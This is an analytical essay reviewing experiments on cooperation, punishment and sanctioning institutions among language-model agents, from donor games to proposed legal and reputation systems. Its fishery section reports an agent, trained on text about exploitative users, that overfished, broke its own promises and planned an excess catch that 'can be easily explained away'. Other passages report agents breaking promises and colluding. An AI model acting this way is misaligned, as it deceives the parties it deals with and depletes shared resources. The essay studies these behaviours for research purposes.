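Language-model agents, which are large language models that make repeated decisions on their own, fall somewhere between the players in evolutionary models and people in a laboratory. Their training gives them tendencies that differ from one model to another, but researchers can fill a whole population with copies of one model, which they can't do with people. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, did this with three models that newer ones have since replaced: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each population played the same game, first without punishment and then with it.

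### The donor game

Twelve agents each start with 10 units of a resource. In every round they meet in pairs, and one agent, the donor, decides how much to give the other, the recipient. The recipient gets twice what the donor gives. The roles switch in the next round. The game lasts 12 rounds, but the agents do not know this. They are told to finish with as many units as possible, so a donor has no immediate reason to give anything.

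Cooperation therefore had to depend on reputation. A donor saw what share of its resources the recipient had given away in the previous round, what the receiver of that gift had given in the round before, and so on for up to three steps. The extra steps matter because an agent that gave nothing may be a free rider, or may have been refusing to help one. Some pairs must have met more than once, because with alternating roles each agent has only six possible partners in twelve rounds, although Vallinder and Hughes report that none did. Even so, donors had little chance to repay earlier gifts directly, because they saw only the recipient's latest gift.

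Gifts compound. If every donor gives away a share d of its holdings D, and every recipient holds R, then after they swap roles the new holdings are

$$D' = R + 2dD, \qquad R' = (1-d)D$$

| Share given away in every round | Average holdings after 12 rounds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10 |
| 20% | 37 |
| 50% | 394 |
| 80% | 5,413 |
| 100% | 30,720 |

After each game, the six richest agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, and each modified those strategies to write its own in one sentence. Each run lasted ten generations, and Vallinder and Hughes did five runs for each model.

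### Gifts without punishment

Only the Claude populations clearly became more cooperative over the generations. In a short version of the paper with the same title, Vallinder and Hughes (2025) plot average holdings in the thousands for Claude agents, the hundreds for Gemini agents and the tens for GPT-4o agents. These gaps exaggerate the differences in generosity, because raising gifts from 50 to 80 percent multiplies holdings by almost 14. The pattern was the same when gifts grew by a factor of 1.5 or 3 instead of 2.

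Two of the five Claude populations failed to build cooperation. Their average gifts in the first generation were 44 and 47 percent, compared with 50, 53 and 54 percent in the three that succeeded. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a population needs to start above some threshold, as in the evolutionary models with tipping points. The two failures did start lowest, but that would happen by chance one time in ten if the starting level made no difference. Vallinder and Hughes ran ten more Claude populations, which would be a good test of the idea, but published only those populations' holdings and not their first gifts.

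It is also unclear whether selection made the Claude agents more generous. New Claude agents often gave more than the survivors whose strategies they had read, while new GPT-4o agents gave less. Claude may have tended to make any strategy more generous when rewriting it. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge they can't rule this out.

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, used a control to check whether selection caused their agents to improve. The agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, solved arithmetic problems, and new agents received modified copies of successful agents' instructions. In the control, the researchers removed agents and chose the parents of new ones at random. Accuracy still rose from 38 to 67 percent, compared with 37 to 94 percent when the market rewarded accuracy. The rise in the control was not statistically significant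 over ten runs, but it is large enough that the donor game needs a similar control.

The strategies became longer and more elaborate, especially Claude's, but not always more sensible. One Claude agent in the tenth generation gave a weighted average of the last three gifts it could see plus 19 percentage points, with a separate rule for recipients who had given less than 24 percent. Under these rules, a recipient who had given 23 percent would receive 46 percent, while one who had given 24 percent would receive only 43 percent if the two earlier gifts were also 24 percent.

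Claude agents also seem not to have used the longer record for its main purpose, which was to tell punishment apart from free riding. In *Claude Cooperates! Exploring Cultural Evolution in LLM Societies*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Hughes said that in preliminary tests Claude agents treated agents that had refused to help a free rider much like free riders. Claude agents cooperated less when donors could see only one step back, but perhaps only because the donors then knew less about how generous the population was.

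### The same game with punishment

In the second version, donors could also spend x units to remove 2x from the recipient. The counts below are based on the assumption that the published percentages cover all 7,200 encounters in the five runs of each model.

| Model | Holdings without punishment | Effect of adding punishment | Encounters with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Thousands | Rose | 0.06% (about 4) |
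| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Hundreds | Fell substantially | 14.29% (about 1,029) |
| GPT-4o | Tens | Little change | 1.65% (about 119) |

Vallinder and Hughes attribute Gemini's losses to too much punishment. That is plausible, because each unit given away makes the group one unit richer, while each unit spent on punishment makes it three units poorer. But they did not report whom the agents punished. Gemini agents may have punished generous agents, as students in Muscat did, or punished free riders so often that the losses outweighed any benefit. Without that information, the experiment can't test the first claim, that norms determine who is punished.

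### Why Claude gained without punishing

The Claude population gained the most from punishment but used it only four times. Those punishments can have affected at most four of the fifty generations, so punishment can hardly have worked by making free riders poor enough to be eliminated.

The threat of punishment alone may have been enough to increase giving, as it was at first in Zurich. The agents' instructions reminded them that others might punish them. If that threat worked, Claude agents should have given more from the first generation, but Vallinder and Hughes did not compare first-generation gifts with and without punishment. Running a version that keeps the reminder but makes punishment impossible would also help show whether the wording alone changes how much agents give.

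Other experiments give mixed evidence on whether language models respond to deterrence. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) questions whether they understand it, because even the most cooperative models it tested much preferred rewarding to punishing. But in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), where agents depended on their reputations, an agent running on DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner explicitly compared an immediate gain of 1 with the later loss of benefits worth 5 a round, and cooperated.

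That agent expected to lose future help, not to pay a fine, and this threat already existed in the basic donor game. In an example from Vallinder and Hughes, the donor has 74 units and the recipient 56. If donors usually give half, refusing deprives the recipient of 74 units and saves the donor 37. Punishing could take at most the recipient's 56 units, and the donor would have to spend 28. Among generous agents, then, withholding a gift does more damage than punishing, and the donor saves units instead of spending them. Claude agents therefore had little need to punish. GPT-4o agents had more need, since losing a small gift is not much of a threat, but they rarely punished and gained little from it.

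Chance could also explain the difference. Vallinder and Hughes report that more Claude populations improved substantially with punishment than without it. Even if all five populations with punishment had improved substantially, compared with three of five without it, randomly assigning the same ten results would put both failures in the version without punishment 22 percent of the time. Average holdings are no more reliable, because holdings compound and one very successful run can dominate the average. Each Claude run cost $10.21, so a hundred would have cost only about $1,000.

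### An amplifier reading for models

Vallinder and Hughes find the results unsurprising. They argue that if a model's agents can't sustain cooperation by withholding gifts, they are unlikely to use costly punishment well. This argument is close to the amplifier reading, with a model's training in place of a society's norms.

The results fit this argument only roughly. Gemini agents cooperated more than GPT-4o agents without punishment, and in the best runs they started almost as generously as Claude agents, but punishment hurt them most. GPT-4o agents had little to lose, since an agent that never gives or receives anything still finishes with 10 units. More importantly, there were only three models, each a single case much like one city in the sixteen-city experiment, and they differ in many ways besides their willingness to cooperate. Nobody measured their norms separately, for example by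 asking each model which acts deserve punishment.

Single-model populations also differ from most real settings, where agents from different companies would meet. In the interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Vallinder described one run that started with four agents of each model. Its agents ended up only slightly richer than those in the GPT-4o-only population, and their holdings declined a little over time. He suspected that the GPT-4o agents first exploited the others, which then became less generous. He also expected that one or two GPT-4o agents would do badly in an established Claude population, because the Claude agents would stop giving to them, but he had not tested this.

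Instructions could make the less cooperative models more generous. GPT-4o agents gave much more when Vallinder assigned them all a personality he expected to favour cooperation. However, he never saw their cooperation grow from one generation to the next, as he did with Claude agents.

### Evidence from newer models

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the punishment version with newer models. The closest thing to a replication of the basic game is CakeCrusher's GitHub project *cultural_evolution*, which charts one run with OpenAI models and does not include punishment.

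Related experiments suggest that the donor game's ranking of companies, which put OpenAI last, no longer holds. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, asked four newer models to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and simulated which would take over a population. Starting from equal numbers, cooperative strategies took over in 45 to 70 percent of simulations with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini, depending on the prompt, and in 39 to 49 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the models wrote the strategies on request, so the result reflects how well they write each kind rather than how they would choose to behave. With the plainest prompt, GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies earned less than half as much as its cooperative ones, perhaps only because it writes aggressive strategies badly.

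Newer models are not reliably more cooperative either. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated populations of hundreds of agents and found that, when agents put their own gain first, more recent models tended to produce worse results for the group. *CoopEval* reports that recent models consistently defect in dilemmas they face only once. According to *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), models that reason at length before answering cooperate less and punish non-cooperators less than models that do not.

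There are also signs of progress on the distinction that Claude 3.5 Sonnet seems to have missed. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) found that most of the model families it tested are moving towards a norm called simple standing, which excuses a donor for refusing to help someone in bad standing. A model that judges others this way might also be better at choosing whom to punish, but judging a described case is easier than acting on the same principle in a long game.

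Newer models given the option to punish in public goods games have produced conflicting results. Contributions stayed at 94 to 97 percent with punishment in *Avalon-M1* (2026), but punishment slightly reduced contributions in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026).

### Agents told whom to punish

The agents in the donor game had to work out for themselves what punishment was for. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025) instead assigned eight agents, running on Meta's Llama 3 70B, punishing strategies based on Boyd and Richerson's 1992 model. The agents ate in two groups of four that had agreed to split the bill. Each agent ordered either a cheap meal or an expensive one that it preferred, and ordering the expensive meal counted as defecting.

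Some agents always cooperated and punished defectors, while others cooperated but never punished. Reluctant cooperators defected until someone punished them. Moralists cooperated and punished defectors, but also punished anyone who failed to punish. After each meal, an agent A compared its payoff with that of a randomly chosen agent B and adopted B's strategy with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\pi_B-\pi_A)}}$$

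An agent two points behind therefore switched 88 percent of the time. The researchers ran six simulations of ten rounds each.

| Reluctant cooperators at the start | Model decides the penalty | Target loses 3 per unit spent | Target loses 6 per unit spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 8 | Reluctant cooperators took over | Punishers and moralists remained | Moralists took over |
| 3 of 8 | Reluctant cooperators dominated | Moralists took over | Punishers and moralists remained |

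Warnakulasuriya and colleagues call these results preliminary, and they ran only one simulation for each combination. The agents followed their assigned strategies reliably, so the norm about whom to punish came from the researchers. No strategy punished an agent for ordering the cheap meal, although moralists could punish cooperators for failing to enforce the norm. The simulations therefore left out the kind of antisocial punishment that stopped cooperation in Rand and Nowak's model. They show that punishment can spread a norm already written into the agents' instructions, if the penalty is large enough. When the researchers let the model choose the size of the penalty, defection won both times, probably because the model set penalties too low.

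## Public goods games with punishment among language-model agents

In the donor game, agents could penalise a free rider by refusing to give to it. They can't do this in a public goods game, where every contribution benefits all members equally, so punishment is the only way to single anyone out. Most of the human experiments used this game, which allows a fairly direct comparison with agents. In two such comparisons from 2026, punishment mostly lowered contributions or left them unchanged.

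### Contributions with and without punishment

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested twelve downloadable (open-weight) models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. Four copies of a model played ten rounds with the same payoffs and punishment costs as the students in the sixteen-city experiment. The option to punish significantly lowered final-round contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, in the worst case by 53 percent of the endowment. Bin Tareaf mentions no gains in the other five.

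The median model used punishment in 97 percent of its runs, and the median spending was 2.5 points per agent per round. Each point took a total of four tokens from the punisher and the target, so punishment reduced the average agent's earnings by 10 tokens a round, while moving a group from giving nothing to giving everything raises them by only 12 tokens.

Contributions fell more among models that spent more on punishment, with a rank correlation of −0.84 across eleven models. The two that never punished, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, gave the same amounts in both versions. Bin Tareaf concludes that the agents responded to punishment by giving less, whereas people usually give more. But falling contributions can also provoke punishment, and the correlation doesn't account for whom the agents punished.

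*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, by the independent researcher Po Han Teo, gives evidence on whom the agents punished. The study used the sixteen-city rules with six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 model, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The last two columns show how many more punishment points an agent received for each extra token it gave, so a positive number means more generous agents received more punishment.

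| Size | Final contribution without punishment | Final contribution with punishment | Change | Extra points per token given, all rounds | Extra points per token given, round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 9.78 | 9.53 | −0.25 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 1.5B | 12.99 | 10.79 | −2.20 | 0.62 | 1.41 |
| 3B | 11.45 | 9.12 | −2.32 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| 7B | 15.56 | 13.59 | −1.97 | 0.54 | −0.54 |
| 14B | 12.47 | 10.29 | −2.18 | 0.41 | 1.04 |
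| 32B | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.51 | −0.25 | −0.30 |

Contributions fell with punishment at all six sizes, while in the human data that Teo uses for comparison they rose by about 12 tokens. The study gives no margins of error for these changes, and the smallest could easily be due to chance. But if punishment had no effect and the sizes were independent, contributions would fall at all six only one time in 64.

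### Room for improvement

Many of these models had little room to give more. Without punishment, eight of the eleven models with complete results in Bin Tareaf's experiment ended the game giving at least 78 percent of their endowment. That could explain why their contributions did not rise with punishment, but not why some fell. It also cannot explain Teo's results, because those agents ended the game giving between 8.0 and 15.6 of 20 tokens.

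A more general reason is that these agents' contributions rarely declined. In the sixteen cities, punishment helped partly by stopping contributions from falling. Of Bin Tareaf's eleven models, seven gave more in the last round than in the first, three gave the same, and one, Qwen3-32B, went from 15 percent of its endowment to nothing. A gain from punishment in Qwen3-32B would have been good evidence for the creator reading, but the paper reports none.

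Both experiments tested the 7B and 14B versions of Qwen 2.5 under nearly the same rules. Without punishment, the 7B model's final contribution was about 9.6 tokens in one experiment and 15.6 in the other, and the 14B model's was about 15.8 and 12.5. Prompts and technical settings therefore seem to have changed contributions by more than punishment did for any model size in the table. In a prisoner's dilemma, Bin Tareaf found that swapping the order of the two actions in the prompt cut Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points.

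Teo tested one such detail, the penalty's name, by calling it a deduction, a fee, points or punishment at four of the sizes. Final contributions were lower with the penalty than without it in 15 of the 16 combinations, and half a token higher in the other. The penalty therefore produced no clear gain under any of these names, but the size of the loss varied across them, from almost nothing to 6.6 tokens.

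### Punishing the most generous member

At 1.5B, 7B and 14B, agents that gave more received more punishment. If the figures in the table count points from the whole group, each extra token given at 1.5B cost the giver 1.9 tokens in punishment, on top of the 0.6 tokens that giving itself costs. At 32B, each extra token given saved the giver 0.75 tokens in punishment, slightly more than the 0.6 it cost to give. Punishment therefore made giving worthwhile only with the largest model, but contributions still fell by half a token.

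Andrews found that larger contributions did not bring more punishment in any of the sixteen cities, whereas they did in the 1.5B, 7B and 14B models. Revenge probably explains much of the antisocial punishment among people, but Teo found no sign of revenge among the agents. The correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next was between −0.13 and 0.12 at every size. At 1.5B and 14B, the agents already punished generous members in the first round, when there was nothing to avenge. Teo suggests that they reacted automatically to whoever stood out. The 7B model does not fit this account, because it punished low contributors more in the first round and only later punished high contributors more.

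The revenge test may be weaker than it looks. The printed prompt for the punishment decision lists what each member gave in the current round but contains no record of earlier punishment. If the agents saw nothing else, they did not know that anyone had punished them and so could not have retaliated. The printed prompts for the contribution decision do not mention punishment either. In Zurich, contributions jumped as soon as people knew that others could punish them, but these agents may never have been told this.

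The agents also seem to have learned little during the game. When Teo asked the 32B model how much it would give for each possible average contribution by the others, its answers rose by 0.47 to 0.70 tokens for each extra token in that average, much like those of human conditional cooperators. Over ten rounds, however, its contributions did not decline as people's do, and it almost never gave less when told that a round was the last. Among people, punishment works largely by changing what the target does next, so if an agent does not adjust to what happens in the game, punishing it mostly destroys tokens.

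The findings about targets are less secure than those about contributions. They changed considerably with the name of the penalty, and Teo says they need replication. When the software could not read an agent's reply, it recorded zero punishment. Random failures would only have made the patterns look weaker, but failures that were more common after certain contributions could have distorted the patterns.

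Still, a high starting level of cooperation did not ensure good use of punishment. Among the six model sizes, those that gave more without punishment tended to punish generous members more, with a rank correlation of 0.89. The 7B model gave the most and punished generosity, while the 32B model gave the least and was the only one to punish low contributors more. In Bin Tareaf's experiment, the model whose contributions fell by 53 percent of its endowment must have given at least 78 percent before the drop, because no model that started at 53 percent or higher gave less than that.

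Punishment produced no clear gains in either experiment, so neither supports the creator reading. Both also count against the simple version of the amplifier reading, in which punishment adds most where cooperation is already high. They do not rule out the version about norms, because an agent may be in the habit of giving without having a view about who deserves punishment. It may contribute half its tokens because that is a common answer in its training data, yet have no tendency to penalise those who give less. Neither experiment measured norms about punishment separately.

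### A choice between groups

The best human evidence for the view that punishment creates cooperation came from an experiment in which people could move between a group with sanctions and one without. *Corrupted by Reasoning* adapted that experiment for groups of seven agents, all running on the same model, over 15 rounds. The payoffs and the prices of punishment and reward were the same as in the human experiment. The agents' labels changed every round, which made feuds difficult.

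The study compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The fifth column shows what agents would have earned without sanctions, which is 40 tokens a round plus 0.6 times the average contribution.

| Model | Chose sanctions | Average contribution | Punishments per reward | Earnings without sanctions | Actual earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
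| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.6% | 18.7 | 0.06 | 51.2 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.9% | 14.9 | 0.50 | 48.9 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.5% | 14.3 | 0.05 | 48.6 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 97.5% | 13.7 | 0.00 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 70.5% | 12.6 | 0.88 | 47.5 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 100% | 11.1 | 0.71 | 46.6 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 42.9% | 9.3 | 0.22 | 45.6 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview (one run) | 47.6% | 9.2 | 0.08 | 45.5 | 43.5 |
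| o1-mini | 28.0% | 5.4 | 0.60 | 43.2 | 39.8 |

The first four models, all non-reasoning, gave more on average than any of the reasoning models. People in the original experiment used 1.66 punishments per reward, so every model relied more on rewards than people did. In this game, a reward leaves the group's total unchanged because the recipient gains exactly what the giver spends, while each punishment reduces the total by four tokens.

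The earnings again show that generous agents can use punishment badly. GPT-4o-mini contributed more than GPT-4o but earned almost 7 tokens less per round. At its highest effort setting, o3-mini contributed 12.6 tokens but earned less than the 40 it would have had if nobody had contributed or punished, though this result comes from a single run.

Human participants had moved towards the sanctioning group as free riding became unprofitable. Agents running on o1-mini moved away from it, and their contributions eventually fell to zero. One agent's explanation was that giving nothing would maximise its own earnings in a group that could not enforce cooperation. The human migration had depended on a few participants who punished early at their own expense, and a group of identical free riders may have no such members.

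These results weakly favour the amplifier reading, since three of the four most generous models chose sanctions almost every time, while the least generous mostly did not. The support is weak because the researchers did not run a version without the option of sanctions, in which Llama-3.3-70B might have given just as much.

### Managers with the power to punish

Giving one agent all the power to punish seems, at first, to have worked much better. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested models from six companies. Some were among the more capable models in this line of research, although newer ones have since overtaken them. Groups of five played 20 rounds, and each token contributed returned 0.32 tokens to every member. In some versions, one agent was the manager and only it could see what each member gave. The manager could spend up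 to 10 tokens a round on punishment and 10 on rewards, and each token lowered or raised the target's earnings by three.

The table shows how often agents gave anything, with their average contribution out of 20 tokens in brackets. Each group in the table consisted of copies of one model and had no manager. The researchers ran the version without messages twice, once in each of two experiments.

| Model | No messages, first set | No messages, second set | Public and private messages |
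|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% (10.0) | 100% (10.0) | 100% (19.9) |
| GPT-4o | 99.7% (9.95) | 99.5% (9.95) | 100% (10.0) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% (12.0) | 55.5% (5.6) | 93% (18.5) |
| DeepSeek V3 | 64% (8.4) | 97% (9.7) | 100% (15.1) |
| Grok 3 | 16% (1.5) | 4.5% (0.4) | 95% (19.0) |
| Qwen Plus | 0% (0.0) | 0% (0.0) | 62% (5.7) |

With a manager, Grok's cooperation rate rose from 16 to 100 percent, and Qwen's rose from zero to between 56 and 76 percent, depending on how the group got its manager. Claude's rate was already 100 percent and could not rise. Managers therefore appear to have increased cooperation far more among defectors than among cooperators, which would favour the creator reading.

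But groups with a manager could also exchange messages, and messages alone raised Grok's rate to 95 percent and Qwen's to 62 percent, and doubled Claude's contributions. Adding a manager raised Grok's rate by about 5 more points and changed Qwen's by between −6 and 14. Differences this small could be due to chance, since Gemini's rate differed by 40 points between the two sets of runs under the same conditions.

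The comparison is cleaner in groups that mixed five of the six models, because they could exchange messages with or without a manager. With an elected manager, all six mixes cooperated 99 to 100 percent of the time. Without one, the mix that excluded Qwen reached 99.5 percent, while the five that included it reached 80.5 to 90 percent. The manager made almost no difference where everyone was willing to cooperate, but added 9 to 19.5 percentage points where one member was a persistent free rider.

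This is the best sign in these experiments that the power to punish can raise cooperation among agents. However, the version without a manager had only two trials per mix, and managers could give rewards as well as punish. The gain was largest in groups with an unwilling member, the opposite of what the second claim about norms predicts. Those groups still had several cooperative members, so they did not lack norms. With four Claude agents and one Qwen agent, cooperation reached 99.5 percent without any manager.

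In another experiment, Seyedin and colleagues put one model in charge of four copies of another. They recorded no punishments or rewards in any of the six pairings, yet groups of Qwen workers cooperated 91 to 95 percent of the time. The managers may not have needed to punish anyone, and any effect they had must have come from the threat of punishment, their messages or the example they set.

Good cooperators were not always the best managers either. When managers led copies of themselves, GPT-4o's groups ranked fifth of six by earnings, while Grok's ranked second. The workers explain part of this difference, but groups of Qwen workers also contributed 19.0 tokens under a Grok manager and only 13.4 under a GPT-4o manager. Neither manager punished, so better-aimed punishment cannot explain the gap.

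Hiding the source of punishment protects human punishers from revenge, but here it made some agents slightly less honest. Seyedin and colleagues counted a promise as broken when an agent gave much less than it had said it would. When agents no longer learned who had punished them or why, the share of broken promises rose from zero to 2.0 percent for Claude, 2.4 percent for GPT-4o and 4.3 percent for Grok. Qwen broke more than a fifth of its promises in both conditions.

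### Rules that agents vote for

In *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026) compared rules that agents wrote for themselves with rules from an automated search. Groups of six agents running on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B played a public goods game for 40 rounds and could always pay to punish each other. Every ten rounds, an overseer removed the poorest player. Some groups had no written rules, and others could propose and vote on rules every ten rounds. The remaining groups received rules from an evolutionary search, in which a language model repeatedly rewrote sets of rules and kept those that scored well in test games.

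The winning set of rules from the search required agents to contribute all 10 tokens, to spend one token on punishing anyone who gave less, and to announce that they would contribute fully. The researchers also ran the voting version in two other environments. Agents did not adopt a rule to punish each other at their own expense in any of the 30 runs. In 29 runs they adopted other penalties, such as an automatic deduction from anyone who gave too little, but the simulation did not carry these out.

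Niranjani and colleagues attribute the difference to a group's reluctance to impose sanctions on its own members. The prompts may also have contributed. The instructions for the search described the punishment action and asked for rules that resist free riding. The instructions for proposing and voting on rules mentioned neither, though the agents had learned from the game's instructions that they could punish. The agents also voted only four times in the public goods game, without seeing how other groups did. Most groups of students at Brown also began by banning all punishment, but they changed their minds after voting several times and seeing other groups' results.

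The evolved rules scored 0.47 on the researchers' measure of stability, which has a practical maximum of about 0.6. The agents' own rules scored 0.38, and games with no rules scored 0.34. But the records show no spending on punishment in any of these games. The instruction to contribute everything may have been enough by itself, or the threat of punishment may have helped. Rerunning the game with only the punishment rule removed would show which.

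Groups without written rules had the same power to punish but never used it, and they did worst. A clear instruction about how to behave raised the score, which favours the amplifier reading if a written rule counts as a norm.

Such a norm can also do harm. The researchers later lowered the multiplier so that each token contributed returned only 0.75 tokens to the whole group. Agents with the evolved rules kept contributing and scored lowest, at 0.48, compared with 0.54 for groups that wrote their own rules and 0.51 for those with none. Boyd and Richerson had warned that punishment can preserve a harmful rule, but these agents followed one without needing to be punished.

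### Selfish strategies and a single bad member

A proper test of the creator reading would have to start with agents that do not cooperate. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, designed a simulation that allows this, because researchers can give the agents altruistic or selfish strategies at the start. The agents harvest a shared resource that grows back, without being told how their choices affect their earnings. They can pay to punish others, they see how well some of the others are doing, and each round they propose and vote on a norm in plain language.

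Gupta and colleagues report that punishment and learning from others can produce cooperation in groups running on different models, although the models vary in how well they sustain it. This supports the view that punishment creates cooperation more directly than the other experiments do. However, the agents also learn from each other and vote on norms, so the cooperation cannot be attributed to punishment alone. In simpler simulations with rule-following agents instead of language models, cooperation faded after the researchers switched punishment off.

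Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, studied the opposite problem, a cooperative group with one bad member. They trained some copies of the model Qwen3-32B on invented documents that described users of AI assistants as mostly exploitative, and other copies on documents that described users as mostly wanting to help others. They then had agents fish from a shared lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. The remaining stock doubles after each month's catch, so five agents can take 10 tons each a month indefinitely.

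Groups of five agents with no training on text about exploitative or helpful users kept the lake's fish stock from collapsing for the full 12 months in all five runs. When one of the five was trained on text about exploitative users, none of 15 groups lasted the year, and they survived 3.7 months on average. When that agent was instead trained on text about helpful users, 14 of 15 groups lasted the year. In the first month, the agent trained on exploitation caught 23.3 tons on average, while the others caught 10. It often promised to take less, but then exceeded its own stated limit 82 percent of the time. In one run, it planned a catch slightly over the limit because the excess "can be easily explained away".

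The documents described how people use AI and gave no instructions about fishing or free riding. Expectations about other people also seem to explain part of the difference in cooperation between countries, and between the two neighbourhoods in Newcastle. But here the researchers created the expectations themselves, so the change in behaviour must have come from the training. A control model trained on documents about misaligned AI did less damage, and 5 of 15 groups lasted the full year.

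The fishery had no punishment, so the other four agents could only object. The experiment therefore does not support one reading over the other, but it shows how little time there might be for enforcement to work. If one agent takes 23.3 tons a month and the others keep taking 10 each, the lake holds about 73 tons at the start of the second month and 20 at the start of the third. A free rider in a public goods game does less lasting damage, because its choice in one round does not reduce what the group can earn in the next.

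## Sanctioning institutions proposed for AI agents

Several designs published in 2026 would give agents, or the organisations that run them, the kind of sanctions the fishery lacked. Most exist only on paper, but one system for rating agents has been running since January 2026.

### Narrowing an agent's standing

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a legal architecture for agents that work for different organisations and deal with each other. Each agent is registered to a person or company that is responsible for what it does. The agent carries contracts written partly as code, and a program checks each action against them before the agent can take it, so a payment above the agent's limit fails.

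Some breaches will get past that check, and the proposal deals with them in four steps:

1. An agent that notices a breach while dealing with another agent reports it.
2. The system verifies the report. Verification would probably rest on records that the architecture already collects. Each side's software signs a statement of which rule it applied and what it decided, and the system compares the two.
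3. Each organisation that deals with the offending agent narrows what it will let that agent do, in proportion to the breach.
4. After the breach has been remedied, they restore the agent's standing.

A serious breach can end the authority of the agent and any agents it created, after whatever notice and time to fix the breach the contract allows. Agents are not legal persons, so the owner would have to bring any appeal, through the contract's dispute procedure or in court.

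This sanction is modelled on a story about the BaMbuti, forest hunters in central Africa, which the anthropologist Colin Turnbull published in the early 1960s. A hunter named Cephu secretly set his net in front of everyone else's. The band took back the meat and refused to speak to him for hours, and even a youth of low standing would not give him a chair. Later that night he joined the singing and was accepted back. Critics say that Turnbull idealised the BaMbuti. Even if his account is accurate, the band already agreed that Cephu had done wrong, and agents from different companies may not agree on what counts as wrong. Simulations of the architecture are under way but have not yet produced published results. Blycha and colleagues want simulations to show, among other things, how often agents would file false or collusive reports.

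### Penalties borrowed from cartel law

In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) look for ways to counter collusion among AI agents that are equivalent to the measures governments use against cartels. Collusion here means undesired cooperation, such as an agreement to keep prices high.

Monitoring agents with no stake in the market would detect violations, or ordinary participants would report them for a bounty. An agent might report, for example, that its competitors seem to be taking turns winning auctions. A human or automated overseer would check the report before paying the bounty. Penalties could lower the offender's score, so that it gets less valuable work, or remove its access to memory, tools or communication channels. Repeat offenders could face restricted dealings, then temporary exclusion, then a permanent ban.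 The first member of a cartel to confess would escape punishment, which gives every member a reason to report the others.

Idowu and colleagues do not describe an appeals process, though the problems they list suggest that agents would need one. Agents might file false reports against competitors, or take turns colluding and confessing to collect the rewards. Agents trained on similar data may also behave alike without coordinating, and an overseer could easily mistake this for collusion.

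### Ratings and deposits

ERC-8004, the system already in use, is a standard for registering and rating agents on blockchains, which are public ledgers that no single company controls. Clients can post scores for an agent, but its owner cannot. The only sanction is lost business. Reviewers can withdraw their own reviews and anyone can post a reply, but nobody rules on disputes. A planned registry for independent checks of agents' work was not yet running when *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined the records up to May 2026.

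| Blockchain | Registered agents | Reviewers flagged as coordinated fakes | Rated agents with no valid reviews once these are removed | Median cost of manipulating a rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 32,343 | 73.5% | 15.8% | 5.5 cents |
| BNB Smart Chain | 90,145 | 59.2% | 77.9% | 0.42 cents |
| Base | 50,985 | 90.6% | 86.8% | 0.27 cents |

A dishonest agent can buy praise for a few cents, and a rival can ruin an honest agent's rating for as little. *AgentValve* (2026) proposes a partial remedy, which is to limit how much honest agents will risk on a cluster of accounts. Adding fake accounts to the cluster does not raise the limit.

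Deposits give agents more to lose. *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols* (2026) describes a system in which providers must deposit money before they can work. If a provider fails to deliver, code takes some of the deposit, puts the provider on probation and bars it from working until it has topped the deposit up. Because code imposes the penalties, no agent has to pay to punish another, which removes the second-order free-rider problem.

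A deposit also helps when agents can abandon a bad name and start again. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models this problem. Suppose an agent could steal $600 from its customers, its established name is worth $500 more to it than a new one, and a new name costs $20 to set up. Stealing and starting again would gain the agent $80, so it must stand to lose a deposit of more than $80 to be deterred. A better reputation may not solve the problem, because it also brings in more business and so more to steal. Deposits also make honest work more expensive and can change how much effort honest agents put in.

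### The argument that institutions only amplify

All these designs need someone or something to decide who has done wrong. The evidence on people and agents suggests an argument that they can only amplify what is already there:

1. Punishment helps only if people or agents aim it at real violations.
2. Among people, prior norms largely decide the aim.
3. AI agents that hold sanctioning power also differ in what they punish.
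4. So a sanctioning institution magnifies whatever dispositions its agents bring, meaning the tendencies they have from training.

The premise about real violations is roughly right but too strict. Suppose an agent gains G by breaking a rule and loses S if punished. The institution punishes a share p of violators and, by mistake, a share q of agents that obeyed. Obeying pays if

$$(p - q)\,S > G$$

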